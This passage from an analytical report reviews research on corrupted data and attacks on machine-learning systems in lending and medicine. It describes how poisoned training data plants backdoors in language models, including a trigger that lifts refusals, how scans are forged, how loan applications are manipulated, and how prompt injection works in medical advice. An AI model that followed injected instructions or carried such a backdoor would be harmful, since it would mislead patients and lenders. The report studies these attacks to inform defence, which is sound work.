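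Papastergios and Gounaris (2025) included errors of that size in *Out in the Wild*, a study of TabPFN, a model that its developers trained once, on more than 100 million artificial tables. To use it on loans, a bank would give it labelled past loans along with the new applications, without training it again. The researchers corrupted 67 real datasets by removing values, swapping categories and multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a mistake with units might do. They put errors in 10%, 20% or 40% of the records.

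These errors changed the model's internal representation of correct records as well as corrupted ones. Using clean past records reduced the change in most settings, especially when the errors were swapped categories. This kind of model takes past cases as part of its input for each decision, so an error in an old loan file can affect a new applicant without any retraining. The researchers mainly measured the representations and how well a simple classifier could separate them, so the figures do not show how many loan decisions would have changed.

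### Wrong labels in the test set

The tolerance for wrong training labels fits Angluin and Laird's result on random flips. Wrong labels in the test set, which developers use to grade a model, don't change the model but do distort its score. If the flips are random, the previous section's formula gives the size of the distortion. For example, a two-class model that is right in 75% of cases will match only 65% of the test labels if 20% of them are wrong. Budach and colleagues measured a similar effect, an underestimate of up to about 10% for each additional 20% of wrong labels. When 40% of the test labels in the phone company's data were wrong, working models scored worse than a baseline that had learned nothing about individual customers.

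Random flips do not change which of two models looks better, but systematic errors can reverse the order. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test loans carry the wrong label because one branch recorded late payers who settled in full as defaults:

| | Matches on the 50 wrong labels | Matches on the 950 correct labels | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that learned the branch's habit | 40 | 880 | 92% | 89% |
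| Model that did not | 10 | 890 | 90% | 93% |

If a faulty import swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" in every loan record, a model trained on those records will learn to approve the wrong people. On test records from the same import, it will score as well as a sound model would on correct records, so a bank comparing the two models on the faulty records would choose the worse one. Budach and colleagues saw a similar effect when they corrupted the labels in both training and test data. Past a certain share of wrong labels, the measured score began to rise again.

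Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for existing label errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged examples whose label conflicted with a model's prediction, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example that the researchers sent for checking. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the labels they checked were errors by this standard. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a collection were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick drawings.

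The algorithm also missed errors. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the test images. Experts then examined 1,000 images that the algorithm had not flagged and judged 16% of them mislabelled, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. In most of these, both the old label and another one fitted the picture. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a single label that was clearly better than the old one.

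When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in the ImageNet test set, the overall ranking of 34 image models stayed largely the same, but the ranking on the mislabelled images alone nearly reversed. On those images, NASNet-large came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Images with a clear correction made up 2.9% of the test set. The researchers increased this share by removing correctly labelled images, and at about 9% ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy by the corrected labels.

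They suggest that large networks learn the labellers' habits more closely than small ones, but they leave open whether this happens in training or because developers have spent years choosing designs by their scores on this test set. The selection of images may also exaggerate the reversal. For ImageNet, the algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions, and an image entered the corrected set only if workers preferred the algorithm's suggestion to the original label. ResNet-50 was therefore bound to do well on the corrected labels, where it came second, and a close relative like ResNet-18 may have shared the advantage. The reversal is best read as a warning for test sets with many errors, since the standard ranking held at the error rate the researchers confirmed.

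### Typing errors, spacing and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested language models by corrupting the way patients' messages were written without changing the facts in them. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Gourabathina had been swapping the gender in patient notes and was surprised to find that formatting errors such as extra white space also changed the models' answers.

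The researchers used 61 cancer cases, with patient summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that affect only one sex. They edited each message in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, exclamation marks, and an uncertain or colourful tone. Four language models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered each version at least three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to use other clinical resources. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of changed recommendations rose above the baseline, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages.

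| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Use clinical resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Because a changed recommendation is not necessarily worse, Gourabathina and colleagues also counted answers that recommended less care than before. Extra spaces raised the rate of such answers by about 4 points each for managing at home and for seeing a clinician. Typing errors raised it by 1.9 points for seeing a clinician and by 1.0 for managing at home, though the second increase is within the margin of error.

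Extra spaces also had an unequal effect. After the program added them to all the messages in the same way, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Data errors that are spread evenly can therefore do more harm to one group.

The results for spacing are easier to interpret than those for tone. A simple program inserted the spaces and typing errors, so the medical facts did not change. Llama 3 rewrote the messages in an uncertain or colourful tone, and the colourful versions of the cancer messages were about 15% longer than the originals. The researchers designed the rewriting to preserve the medical content, but unlike an extra space, new wording can make a symptom sound more or less serious.

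Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports follow-up work, then still under review, in which changes of style and tone did not affect clinicians' judgment. If that holds, the instability comes from the models and not from any real ambiguity in the messages.

### A false detail in a medical case

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) changed the facts instead of the style in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 medical cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*), and gave them to six language models. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers treated the detail as real and elaborated on it. Medical Economics (2025) gives the upper figure as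 83%.

Omar and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding an instruction that warned the model about possible errors reduced the rate of false elaborations but did not eliminate them. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, made no significant difference, which suggests that the false elaborations were not just occasional chance errors. The researchers also found slightly higher odds of a false elaboration when the case description was short.

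The researchers describe these details as attacks, but similar ones can enter a medical record by accident, for example when dictation software mishears the name of a test. Invented names are unusual errors because a model could in principle notice that no such test exists. If a nurse files a real potassium result under the wrong patient, a model can't detect the mistake from the number alone, and a doctor who saw only that file might accept it too. The study therefore measured how often models fail to question errors they could have caught. It does not show how often they would miss a plausible error, or how many of the false elaborations would have changed a patient's treatment.

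GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so neither study's percentages should be applied to current models without a new test. Research in 2026 has turned to related questions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how the framing of a patient's question affects medical answers. The Mount Sinai group that ran the study of invented details then tested models on false claims in clinical notes and on social media. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, co-author Girish Nadkarni says the systems can still pass on false information.

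### Rules, scores and language models compared

These experiments partly support a common view that a rule goes wrong exactly where the field it reads is wrong, a score changes gradually, and a language model may correct an error or build on it.

For rules, the claim follows mostly from logic. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a monthly income below 2,000, and 200 of its 10,000 applicants have a wrong income on file. These errors can cause at most 200 wrong decisions, and only where the false and true figures lie on opposite sides of 2,000. The applicant who earns 3,500 passes this rule whether her file says 3,500 or 42,000, while the same error would add about 2.6 to an uncapped score. Rules work less well when wording varies. A rule that looks for "self-employed" misses every record that says "freelance", whereas the classifiers of Budach and colleagues performed only slightly worse when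 the same category appeared under several names, partly because they could also use other features.

The gradual decline of a statistical score is an average over many cases, and each applicant is still either above or below the threshold. In the experiments with inaccurate live inputs, the decision tree got worse at about the same rate as the linear models, even though each of its steps is a yes-or-no question. The smooth curve reflects the growing number of decisions that flip. Errors in the training data sometimes caused a sudden fall instead, as they did for the linear models on the phone company's data.

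The studies provide better evidence that language models elaborate on errors than that they correct them. Up to 82% of answers built on an invented detail, and some of the rest may have ignored the detail without recognising it as false. Typing errors had little effect on recommendations to use clinical resources, which suggests that the models can often interpret misspellings that would cause an exact-match rule to fail. But the same misspellings changed the advice on managing at home noticeably more often. A bank that replaced a rule with a language model would have fewer failures from spelling but would gain some that are harder to trace, because no single field is wrong.

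### What artificial errors leave out

Most of these experiments spread errors evenly. Budach and colleagues removed values completely at random, so every record had the same chance of losing one. Real errors often share a source, such as a branch, a payroll firm or a hospital, and the people whose records come from that source may have much else in common.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 loan applications are missing the applicant's income. If the gaps are random, a group of 500 recent immigrants will have about 25 of them. But if the credit bureau cannot read foreign payroll records, all 500 gaps may belong to that group. The bank would then have no examples from which to learn how these immigrants' income relates to repayment, even though the share of missing values in the file is still 5%, far below the 40% that classifiers have been found to tolerate in training data. The F1 score for the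 whole file would be almost the same in both cases.

Real gaps can also carry information. In the house data, a missing construction year for the garage usually meant that the house had no garage. Budach and colleagues distinguished such gaps from the ones they added. A lending model might learn that people who leave the income field empty default more often. If a faulty connection later empties the field for ordinary customers, the model will rate them as risky. An experiment that removes values at random would not reproduce this effect.

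Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the confirmed label errors in real collections were systematic rather than random. A photograph of a tiger, for example, is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player", and a model can learn that kind of error as if it were correct.

The supposedly clean starting data may also contain errors. The German loan file became available to researchers in 1994. Ulrike Grömping later found inconsistencies in the table that translates its codes into meanings, and in 2019 she published a corrected version, which Budach and colleagues used. A model trained on the old file could still have got a good test score, because the training and test records came with the same faulty table.

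## Experiments with tampered training data

An attacker who poisons training data chooses which records to add or change, and researchers classify these attacks by their goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker wants to make the model worse for everybody, as a bank's competitor might. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change the decision in a few chosen cases, such as applications that name a particular employer. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer only when an input contains a pattern planted in the training data, called the trigger.

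Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor attack to 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for backdoors in face recognition systems.

The attacker's aim largely determines whether an ordinary test will reveal the attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning usually shows up in the test score because accuracy drops sharply. An attack that makes the model misjudge only the staff of one employer may go unnoticed, because the test set may contain only two or three of them, or none. A test cannot reveal a backdoor if the test set doesn't contain its trigger.

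An attacker can sometimes poison training data without controlling the labels. Antivirus companies, for instance, label files that outsiders send them, and an attacker can design a file that gets a correct label and still plants a backdoor in the model. These clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels.

### Drug doses

After the early attacks on security software, Biggio and colleagues developed the first attack on support vector machines, a family of classifiers that includes the linear one in the previous section's experiments. They treated poisoning as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches for the training examples that maximise the finished model's error.

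Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, extended this approach to linear regression. One of their datasets covers 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so doctors want models that predict the right dose from a patient's age, genes and other medicines. The researchers used 1,400 of the records, a third of them for training. The attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and added records of fake patients with all values in the normal range. These records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data.

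The table shows how far the predicted doses moved at 20% poisoning for ridge regression and a related method, LASSO.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) | Dose changed by at least (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The paper's text describes some of these figures as averages, but its table gives them as quantiles. At 8% poisoning, half of the patients still had their dose changed by at least 75%. The training set had fewer than 500 records, so 8% is only about 40 false patient records.

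An attack this strong would be easy to notice. The median dose before the attack was 30 milligrams a week, and a doctor would probably question a recommendation of 70. Any test on correct records would also show that the model had become useless.

The same attacks did less damage to a model that predicted interest rates on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. That model fitted the loans poorly even before the attack. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that false records have more effect when the genuine ones lie close to a straight line, because the attacker can then place his records far from it. Knowing the exact training data mattered less, since the damage was similar in most cases when the attacker designed his false records on a substitute dataset.

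In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tested a much more limited attacker, who did not know what kind of model the developers would use, had only a smaller set of similar records, and contributed 2% of the data. They chose 2% because the warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who supplied an average of 1.7% each. The false records paired realistic patients with doses from the wrong end of the permitted range.

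Across seven models, the median error rose by about 30%, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about 21%. A hospital could mistake this effect for the result of mediocre data, which makes it more worrying than the larger effect at 20% poisoning. The developers would need correct records to test on or published results for comparison to see that the model should have done better.

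One of the seven, Huber regression, barely changed. It limits the influence of records that lie far from the fitted line, much as the median limits the influence of extreme incomes. But Jagielski and colleagues had already tested it against their stronger attack, and in one case Huber regression's squared error was almost 1,300 times that of their own defence.

### Pictures and articles from the web

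The training sets for large image models contain hundreds of millions of pictures, far too many for anyone to check. The publishers of these sets often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, whoever buys the name controls what later developers download from that site.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker spending 60 dollars a year on lapsed web addresses could have controlled at least 0.01% (about 40,000) of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M. Another collection, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to assemble, so 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed addresses when it was released. Anyone could have bought those addresses for less than 1,000 dollars in total.

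The researchers bought a few such addresses for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the pictures, but supplied none. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

To measure how tampering affects a model, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. They then used this copy to train a model that matches pictures with text. For each attempt, they chose a picture and a wrong class for it, and the model assigned the picture to that class 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter mark a harmless picture as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted specific pictures, so a general accuracy test would probably have missed them unless it happened to include those pictures.

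Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia. Many developers train language models on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a false edit can survive in a copy even if volunteers soon remove it from the live page. Without making any edits, the researchers used the timing of past edits and corrections to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the English articles in a copy. For other languages, the median was 8.2%. They acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

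The researchers searched two of the datasets for pictures that had changed after the address got a new owner, to see whether someone had already used the lapsed addresses. They found no malicious case. The publishers of six datasets have since added digital fingerprints that let developers check whether a picture is still the original. Developers who check the fingerprints are no longer exposed to this attack, so the 60-dollar price describes the situation in 2023.

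### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested whether false articles could make a language model give worse medical information in general, whereas the attacker in the picture experiments wanted a wrong answer about a particular image. They simulated an attack on The Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection that developers use to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments) with medical misinformation. For the whole collection, that would be about 8 megabytes, or roughly a dozen novels.

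The poisoned models were more likely to produce medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. A hospital that chose its model by benchmark score would not have detected the problem. A likely reason for the similar scores is that the benchmarks cover medicine broadly, whereas the misinformation concerned selected topics.

The 0.001% figure is the misinformation's share of all text, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A dozen novels' worth of misinformation could therefore outweigh everything else in the training data about a rarely mentioned drug, whereas misinformation about strokes would be mixed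 with a great deal of correct information. However, most of the medical terms came from PubMed, an archive of medical research, where an outsider cannot publish as easily as on an ordinary website.

### The same 250 documents for small and large models

Bigger language models usually train on more text. If an attacker has to control a fixed share of that text, poisoning gets harder as models grow. To test this assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

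The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every combination three times. The poisoned documents taught the model a simple backdoor: producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

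The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as visible deterioration, and the increase exceeded 200 in all the models by the end of training. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

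Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published half-trained versions of it. They continued its training with documents that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Poisoned documents made up between 0.1% and 5% of the text, but success again depended mainly on how many of them the model was trained on. When they packed many poisoned documents into the same training step, the model needed more of them, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of updates to the model.

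In a third experiment, the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a general model into an assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples determined the attack's success, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5 gave similar results. The poisoned Llama model scored about as well on standard language tests as an unpoisoned one, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

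These experiments did not test a complete attack on a commercial model. Developers train their models further after the first stage to make them helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage would survive this further training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. The backdoor gradually weakened when they trained the Pythia models on more clean text. An attacker might also need more documents to teach a model a much more complex behaviour than producing gibberish, such as approving loans for one group of companies.

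### Share or number

Before this work, researchers usually measured a poisoning attack by the share of training data that the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack Souly and colleagues adopted, assumed a share of 0.1%. For the model with 13 billion parameters, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They needed 250, and they argue that researchers should measure poisoning by the number of poisoned documents. Kearns and Li's theorem, by contrast, sets a limit on the share.

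Both results can be right because they concern different attacks. Kearns and Li's attacker needs as many tampered records on seasonal workers as there are honest ones, because the honest records contradict his. In the backdoor attack, no honest document contains the trigger, so the clean data doesn't contradict what the model learns about it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an attacker adds 250 false records to a small loan file and to a large one, and 5% of the honest borrowers in each file are seasonal workers. The table shows what share of each of three groups is false records. For the second row, the attacker makes all 250 look like seasonal workers. For the third, he gives them all an entry that no honest borrower has.

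| Group of records | File with 10,000 honest loans | File with 1,000,000 honest loans |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| Seasonal workers | 33% | 0.5% |
| Borrowers with the unusual entry | 100% | 100% |

A larger training file protects the bank against an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse or change its decisions on seasonal workers, but it offers little protection against an attack triggered by the unusual entry. The model still needs enough tampered records to learn the pattern, which is why 100 documents could fail where 250 succeeded.

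Other results fit this explanation. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a subgroup that need false records in proportion to the subgroup's size. Müller and colleagues found that an older attack that damages linear models fails against more flexible ones, such as neural networks. The attack's false records have such extreme features that they conflict with almost no honest records, so a flexible model can fit both. This flexibility protects the model's accuracy on ordinary cases, but it also lets a model learn a backdoor without getting worse at anything else.

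Most of the experiments do not show whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is tampered with or on the number of tampered examples. Jagielski and colleagues varied the share in files of a fixed size, so the number rose with it. Alber and colleagues' figure of 0.001% does not by itself show whether the same articles would have worked in a collection ten times larger. An attacker would probably need more articles as the amount of correct text about a disease grows, because the misinformation competes with that text.

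Work by Carlini and colleagues hints that the number of tampered pictures matters more than their share of the data. They say that attacks like earlier ones on a collection of 3 million pictures often need 0.01% of the data, which would be 300 pictures. Their own attack, on a collection more than 100 times larger, worked fairly well with 1,000 pictures, far fewer than the 40,000 that would make up 0.01%. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

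Only Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned examples constant while changing the amount of clean data, and their evidence for simple backdoors is strong within the range they tested. In their fine-tuning experiment, they included exactly one harmful request without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, for every harmful request with it. The additional clean data consisted of harmless requests. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data does not make the poisoned examples less effective, but it does not show what would happen if refusals greatly outnumbered the poisoned examples.

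### Who can add to the training data

An outsider may have no way to tamper with a small medical dataset, but each contributor has a lot of influence over it. In the warfarin data, 2% is about 114 of the 5,700 patients, and one dishonest clinic could supply that many. The organisers know who sent which records, so they can at least compare one clinic's patients with those of the others. A hospital that uses a model someone else trained loses this advantage. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often share trained models because training them is so expensive. The hospital inherits the effects of any poison in the original data, which it may never see.

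By contrast, anyone can contribute to a public web corpus, and each contribution is a tiny part of the whole. The corpus's size gives attackers more places to put their 250 documents, and it offers little protection against backdoors if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. Attackers still have to get their documents past the developer's filters, and they cannot be sure which pages a developer will use unless the developer relies on a published list.

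Banks take in outside data at several points. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, sort the possibilities by what the attacker changes:

- Labels, such as whether a past transaction was fraudulent. Wrong labels make a fraud model miss more fraud.
- Features, such as the details of transactions that a bank sorts into groups to detect risk.
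- Whole records, which can slowly move the line between approval and refusal when the bank retrains a credit or fraud model.
- Updates that a participating bank sends to a credit or fraud model in federated learning.

According to Zeng and colleagues, attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels. A fraudster does not have to break into a bank's database, because the bank records his purchases and repayments there as ordinary business. They also acknowledge that banks keep their data and systems private, which makes results hard to reproduce. The list in their survey is better evidence of where an attack could enter than of how often one would succeed at a real bank.

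An attacker can tamper gradually with a system that keeps learning from its users. If he adds 20 records a month to a file that grows by 5,000, he supplies only 0.4% of the new data, but after a year he has added 240 records. The honest records that arrive in the meantime may weaken what the model learned from his early ones, as clean text did in the Pythia experiment. Whether the attack grows stronger then depends on how quickly the model forgets, which the bank could measure by planting a harmless test pattern in a copy of its model and retraining the copy each month.

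Vassilev and colleagues give the example of factory software that learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm when they change. Because machines wear and their readings drift, engineers retrain the software on recent data. An attacker who can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the software to classify them as normal, so that it raises no alarm during the real attack.

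All these attacks can take effect only after someone trains a model on the tampered data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) says that for medical tools that look up documents or act as agents, prompt injection through a web page or clinical note is often the more pressing risk, since it can work as soon as the model reads the text.

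## Experiments with tampered inputs at the time of decision

An attacker who tampers with a live input changes the case the model is about to decide, not the model itself, and can often tell from the decision whether the change worked. If a bank uses a simple rule, such as refusing everyone with a monthly income below 2,000, the attacker only has to know or guess that number and be able to change one field. The effect of a change on a learned model is harder to predict, so researchers measure it by attacking the model themselves.

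### Altered pixels and forged tumours

An attacker typically evades an image model by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so that the small effects add up. Calculating which way to change each pixel requires the model's parameters. An attacker who doesn't have them can train a similar model and design the altered image on that, and the real model often makes the same mistake. An attacker who can send the real model many images can also work out the changes by trial and error.

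The attacker must also be able to change the pixels. Editing an image file gives him exact control over each one. If he can only change the scene, for instance with a sticker, his pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases in which altered images caused self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes, stop signs to be misclassified as speed limit signs, and high-security systems to misidentify people wearing glasses.

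In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) changed what a medical scan shows, so the attack did not depend on a weakness in any particular model. They trained two neural networks to repaint a small part of a CT scan, which is a three-dimensional X-ray image. One was trained on lung tumours at least 10 millimetres wide and the other on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres. Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre, uses one of the networks to fill the gap, adds noise like the scanner's and pastes the cube back. It runs without human help, so an attacker could install it inside a hospital network that has no internet connection.

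The attacker does not need to know about the software that will read the scan, but must have access to the scan before anyone reads it. To test whether an attacker could get that access, the researchers covertly connected a small device to a CT scanner in a working hospital and intercepted scans. They found that hospitals often do not encrypt this internal traffic, partly because old equipment does not support encryption.

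They then gave 80 scans to three radiologists, who had two to seven years of experience and did not know that some scans were false. They also gave the scans to the software that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 for diagnosing lung cancer. The table shows the number of scans in which each reader found cancer.

| Scans | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
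| 10 real scans with cancer | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 real scans without cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 scans with cancer added | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 scans with cancer removed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These counts come from the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives slightly higher success rates for removing cancer, 94% against the radiologists and 100% against the software.

The researchers next told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of those with removed ones (13 of 15), though these samples are too small for the percentages to be precise. The warning seems to have helped more against added tumours, perhaps because radiologists can inspect a false tumour but have to search the whole lung for signs of a removed one. The radiologists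 also called some real scans false and had little confidence in their answers.

Having a doctor also read the scan would offer little protection against a forged tumour, because the forgery leads the doctor and the software to the same wrong diagnosis. Their agreement would reassure the hospital when it shouldn't. If an attacker instead changes pixels to exploit one model's weaknesses, a doctor will probably still read the scan correctly, and the disagreement may expose the attack. To catch a forged tumour, the hospital would need a copy of the original scan or a record of who had changed the file.

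The screening software is now nine years old, so the study shows what was possible in 2019 but not how current software would perform. More recent attacks on medical images add written words to the image, because newer models read any text in it.

### Records that must stay plausible

An attacker has less freedom to alter a loan file than a picture. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) separates fields that customers can often influence, such as self-reported income, repayment amounts and the number of transactions, from fields they cannot, such as date of birth and account age. The altered values must also be possible, so the number of credit cards must be a whole number, and they must be consistent with each other.

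*TabularBench* (2024), a collection of robustness tests for neural networks that work on tables, expresses these requirements as formulas. Its credit data come from Lending Club, the online lender whose loans Jagielski and colleagues used in their poisoning experiments. Each of the 47 features has to stay within its range in the training data, and ten formulas link features to one another. A data set for detecting fraudulent web addresses has 14 such formulas, including one that prevents the website's name from being longer than the whole address. A third data set, of network traffic from hijacked computers, has 360 constraints, including a maximum size for data packets.

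An attack program for records usually shifts the changeable features in the direction that lowers the estimated risk, moves any impossible value back into its permitted range, rounds values that must be whole numbers, and recalculates features that depend on others. It then checks the model's decision and repeats these steps if the decision has not changed.

The requirement that fields agree sometimes helps the attacker. Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose repayment probability is below 0.85, and an applicant's true probability is 0.84. She earns 3,500 a month and pays 1,050 of it towards debts, a ratio of 30%. If she forges a payslip for 4,600, the higher income alone adds about 0.07 to her score and raises her probability to just under 0.85, so the bank still refuses her. But the bank's software also recalculates the ratio, which falls to 23%. If the ratio has a weight of −0.1 and a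 typical spread of 10 percentage points, this fall adds another 0.07 to her score. Her probability is now 0.86, and her application goes to a loan officer.

Someone who forges a payslip cannot easily change the evidence that reaches the bank by another route. If the salary is paid into an account at the same bank, the account history still shows the original amount every month. To make the file consistent, the forger has to arrange matching payments, which costs money and leaves more traces. A check that compares two independent sources is therefore harder to defeat than one that compares two fields from the same payslip.

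*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* assumes that the attacker knows the model completely. Researchers usually assume this because it gives the defender the hardest test. Few applicants have that knowledge, but Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that use a substitute model. A fraudster could train his own credit model on public loan files, find changes to an application that make it err, and use the same changes against a bank. This works better when lenders' models are more alike.

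Researchers also have to decide how to measure whether anyone would notice the tampering. In a photograph, a change is unnoticeable if it is too small to see. Changing a recorded income from 3,500 to 4,600 makes a visible difference, but neither figure is unusual. *TabAttackBench* (2025) therefore compares attacks by how often they change the model's answer and how conspicuous the altered records are, and examines whether any attack does well on both. An attack that always changes the decision but produces records unlike those of any real customer would probably be caught by a simple check for unusual values.

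The most recent of these benchmarks, *FraudBench* (2026), covers both fraud and credit risk. It tests whether an attacker can evade the detector by changing only the fields that a real attacker could change. It rejects altered records that break the rules of the domain, even if they fool the model. According to *FraudBench*, earlier robustness tests were mostly designed for attacks on images, and earlier fraud benchmarks mainly measured how well models perform when nobody attacks them.

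*FraudBench* also argues that a benchmark for fraud should cover more than neural networks and not rely on accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are fraudulent and the model catches 80 of them. An attack that hides 60 of those 80 lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but the bank now catches 20 frauds instead of 80. The type of model matters because many banks use collections of decision trees, whose output stays constant under most tiny changes to the input and then jumps. An attacker therefore has no smooth slope to follow and needs another way to search.

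*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested four attacks on models of Lending Club loans, then repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another online lender. The attacks included small changes calculated from the model, in one step or many, and crude random corruption. Repeating the experiment makes it less likely that the results depend on one company's data. However, the paper describes the attacks as "stylised approximations of manipulation", and they do not fully represent what borrowers can do, what borrowers would gain from it, or how lenders verify applications.

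These omissions can make a benchmark's estimate of the risk too high or too low. An attack that succeeds on a stored file might fail at a bank that phones the employer. But a benchmark that allows only small changes to a genuine record does not cover a fraudster who invents a whole applicant with a consistent history. The benchmarks are useful for comparing models under the same attack, but a bank cannot use them to work out what share of its applicants could deceive it.

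### Documents that work as instructions

An attacker can mislead a language model by placing ordinary sentences in the text it reads, without knowing its parameters or doing any calculations. Documents reach the model through the same channel as its instructions, so it may follow a request it finds in a document. A developer can put labels around a document to mark it as material to read, but the labels are also text. The model learned in training to follow requests, and whether it ignores one inside a labelled document depends on how well it also learned to respect the label.

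*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. In an indirect one, the instruction reaches the model through other content, such as a web page or a patient's file, and the user may not know about it.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 six-turn conversations between a patient and a model. In the third turn, a program secretly added text to the patient's message. Some of the added text used details of the patient's case to promote a product such as red ginseng. In more dangerous scenarios, the added text used invented studies or guidelines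 to support a harmful drug. The researchers ran each conversation three times per model with the added text and three times without it, for a total of 216 runs.

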